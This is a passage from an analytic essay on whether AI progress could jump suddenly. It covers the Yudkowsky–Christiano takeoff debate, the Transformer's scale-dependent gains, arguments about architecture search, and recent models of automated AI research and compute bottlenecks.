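Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence that improvements can have abrupt effects. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design, yet only humans build power stations, so he infers that a small design change can bring a wide range of new abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and then sold millions of units as soon as it had one. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they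 should miss fewer easy improvements. The weak baselines show that they miss some, but the experiments don't show whether any of these would have as large an effect as the changes that separate human brains from chimpanzee brains.

### Why the date of a discovery matters

The Transformer was the largest improvement in any of the cases, but it caused no obvious jump in the overall trend. Ho and colleagues equate it with nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and they see no clear slowdown afterwards. Christiano said in the debate that the Transformer is hard to spot on a graph of translation quality over time.

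The Transformer's dependence on scale may explain part of this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as $C^{0.328}$, where $C$ is the computation used, rising budgets increased that lead by about 60% a year. Researchers found the design while budgets were small, so they gained its benefit gradually as budgets grew.

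If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023, and developers had been training LSTMs with 1.3 × 10²² operations by then, the fitted curves imply that switching would have made training about 230 times as efficient at once. That is more than five years of progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate. The factor comes from a long extrapolation, and developers would probably not have used so much computation on a design that scaled so poorly. But whatever the exact factor, a scale-dependent improvement becomes more disruptive the longer it stays undiscovered while computation grows.

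Christiano's view allows large improvements to be common, as long as competing researchers find them early, while they are still worth little. The Transformer meets this condition, but the correction of Kaplan's rule does not, because researchers found it only after they had trained large models.

### A billion-dollar architecture search

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also took part in the 2021 debate, discussed a more specific route to sudden progress with a critic online. The critic imagined a leading laboratory spending $1 billion on a single neural architecture search over a slightly new space. The search happens to find a design that becomes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level abilities across most tasks, although no earlier model had come close.

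Shah asked why the laboratory would not have run a $10 million or $100 million search first. A search with a tenth of the money can evaluate a tenth as many designs, or designs a tenth as large. If both searches draw designs at random, the larger one is at most ten times as likely to find AGI. Designs that are almost AGI should also be more common than designs that are AGI, so the cheaper search would probably have found one.

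A simple count supports him. Suppose a design consists of 1,000 choices with ten options each, and only one combination is best. Then 9,000 designs differ from it in one choice, and about 40 million differ in two. If small changes make the design only slightly worse, a search will find one of these near misses long before it finds the best design. The argument fails if every change ruins the design, which Shah calls fragility. But then a search that proceeds by small changes would have nothing to guide it to the best design either.

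The critic replied that architecture searches need not sample designs at random. A search that improves designs step by step might get lucky or take a path that no earlier search had taken, and some near misses could be dead ends that never lead such a search to AGI. The critic also distrusted trends in general, because an extrapolation from data before 2011 would have missed the rise of deep learning. Shah thought that such an extrapolation would have done reasonably well if it had used computation instead of the calendar year, because the change around 2012 was in how much computation people used for neural networks.

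Shah added that extra search brings rapidly diminishing returns. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* random designs scores *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.990 for 100 designs and 0.999 for 1,000. He admitted that real distributions probably have more bad designs and fewer good ones. How much this changes the returns depends on the upper tail of the distribution. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 100 to 1,000 designs raises the expected best from about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the share of designs above a given quality halves each time that quality doubles, testing ten times as many designs raises the typical best tenfold.

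So the dispute depends largely on how rare and how good the exceptional designs are. The random samples from the DARTS image space favour Shah, because the designs differed little and the best was not far above the rest. Regularised evolution also beat random search in NAS-Bench-101, which could not happen if every small change ruined a design. But people had built those spaces around networks that already worked. The gains from whole ideas seem to vary far more in Gundlach and colleagues' work, where most were below a factor of 2 and one may have exceeded 1,000. Gains might be distributed this way in a much wider space that could produce a new kind of architecture, but no published experiment has sampled such a space at random.

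The cases give less support to the claim that size alone could bring a jump. The Transformer's lead did grow with computation, but it only about doubled with each tenfold increase, and the growth was smooth over the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A $100 million search would therefore have given a clear sign of what the $1 billion search would find.

### Automated researchers and the cost of experiments

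More recent arguments about sudden progress depend less on a single great discovery. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI systems took over all the research at a leading AI company while its stock of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would make the automated researchers more capable, and they would then improve the software faster. Forethought states that this needs no discontinuous jumps. Thousands of ordinary improvements would be enough if they were made quickly enough, so showing that large improvements are rare would not refute the argument.

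A shortage of computation for experiments could stop the process. Fixed hardware limits how many models the automated researchers can train at once, and a full training run can take months. Forethought replies that algorithmic improvements also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments, or faster ones, on the same machines. This works best if small experiments identify the improvements that matter for large models.

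*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily additional research labour can make up for a lack of computation. In the baseline model, it does so easily, and progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computation needed for experiments at the size of the leading models, labour can hardly replace computation. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on wages and research computation are limited, and they hope to get a better estimate from randomised trials.

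Two of the cases favour the baseline model. A small, well-tuned test would have identified the Transformer in 2017, and even the LSTM's overlooked gain took many trials to find but no large network. The Chinchilla correction and the dispute over Muon at 1.2 billion parameters favour the alternative, because small runs either missed the effect or gave an unreliable estimate of it. A company that relied on small experiments would find some large improvements and miss others, but there have been too few experiments to estimate the proportion.

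Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition for acceleration without growth in any outside input as a product:

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is that of research effort, which includes people, computation for experiments, and AI systems doing research. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and the acceleration dies out.

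They calculate from existing data that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The 9% comes from reports of how much faster engineers work, so it includes far more than the discovery of new methods.

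They also expect AI to help more with some kinds of research than with others. Checking whether a program runs faster takes little compute, while checking whether a new architecture is better at full scale takes a lot. If AI speeds up only the research that needs little compute, progress may come in short bursts, each followed by a stall. In one of their examples, two necessary processes each take up half of the computation, so making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Hardware limits restrict gains in the same way, since a program that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

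The trials with AI agents fit this expectation so far. On the optimiser track of the NanoGPT contest, agents did well with known methods but made no progress when they had to propose novel ones. But the tests by Chi and colleagues showed that agents can do more than tuning. None of these trials gave agents enough computation to test ideas at the scale of a leading model, so we can't tell from them whether agents would find another improvement like the Transformer.

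More automated researchers will not bring proportionally more discoveries if they have similar ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research with parallel efforts that partly duplicate each other, so doubling research output less than doubles the rate of progress. In random search, the simplest case of this effect, going from 1,000 to 2,000 draws from a bell curve raises the expected best by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The paper's model leaves out limits on computation for training and experiments, so its results concern only whether AI can replace human research labour.

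Forethought and Cunningham and colleagues both take their rates of progress from historical estimates, and the scaling experiments give reason to question whether those rates would hold on fixed hardware. Forethought relies partly on Ho and colleagues' estimate, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of that progress came from growing compute budgets, a contribution that would stop if hardware were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual gains from Gundlach and colleagues' work of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. If progress on fixed hardware resembled the lower figure, the return to research would be less than half of what the higher figure implies, and the productivity gain needed for a self-sustaining acceleration would more than double.
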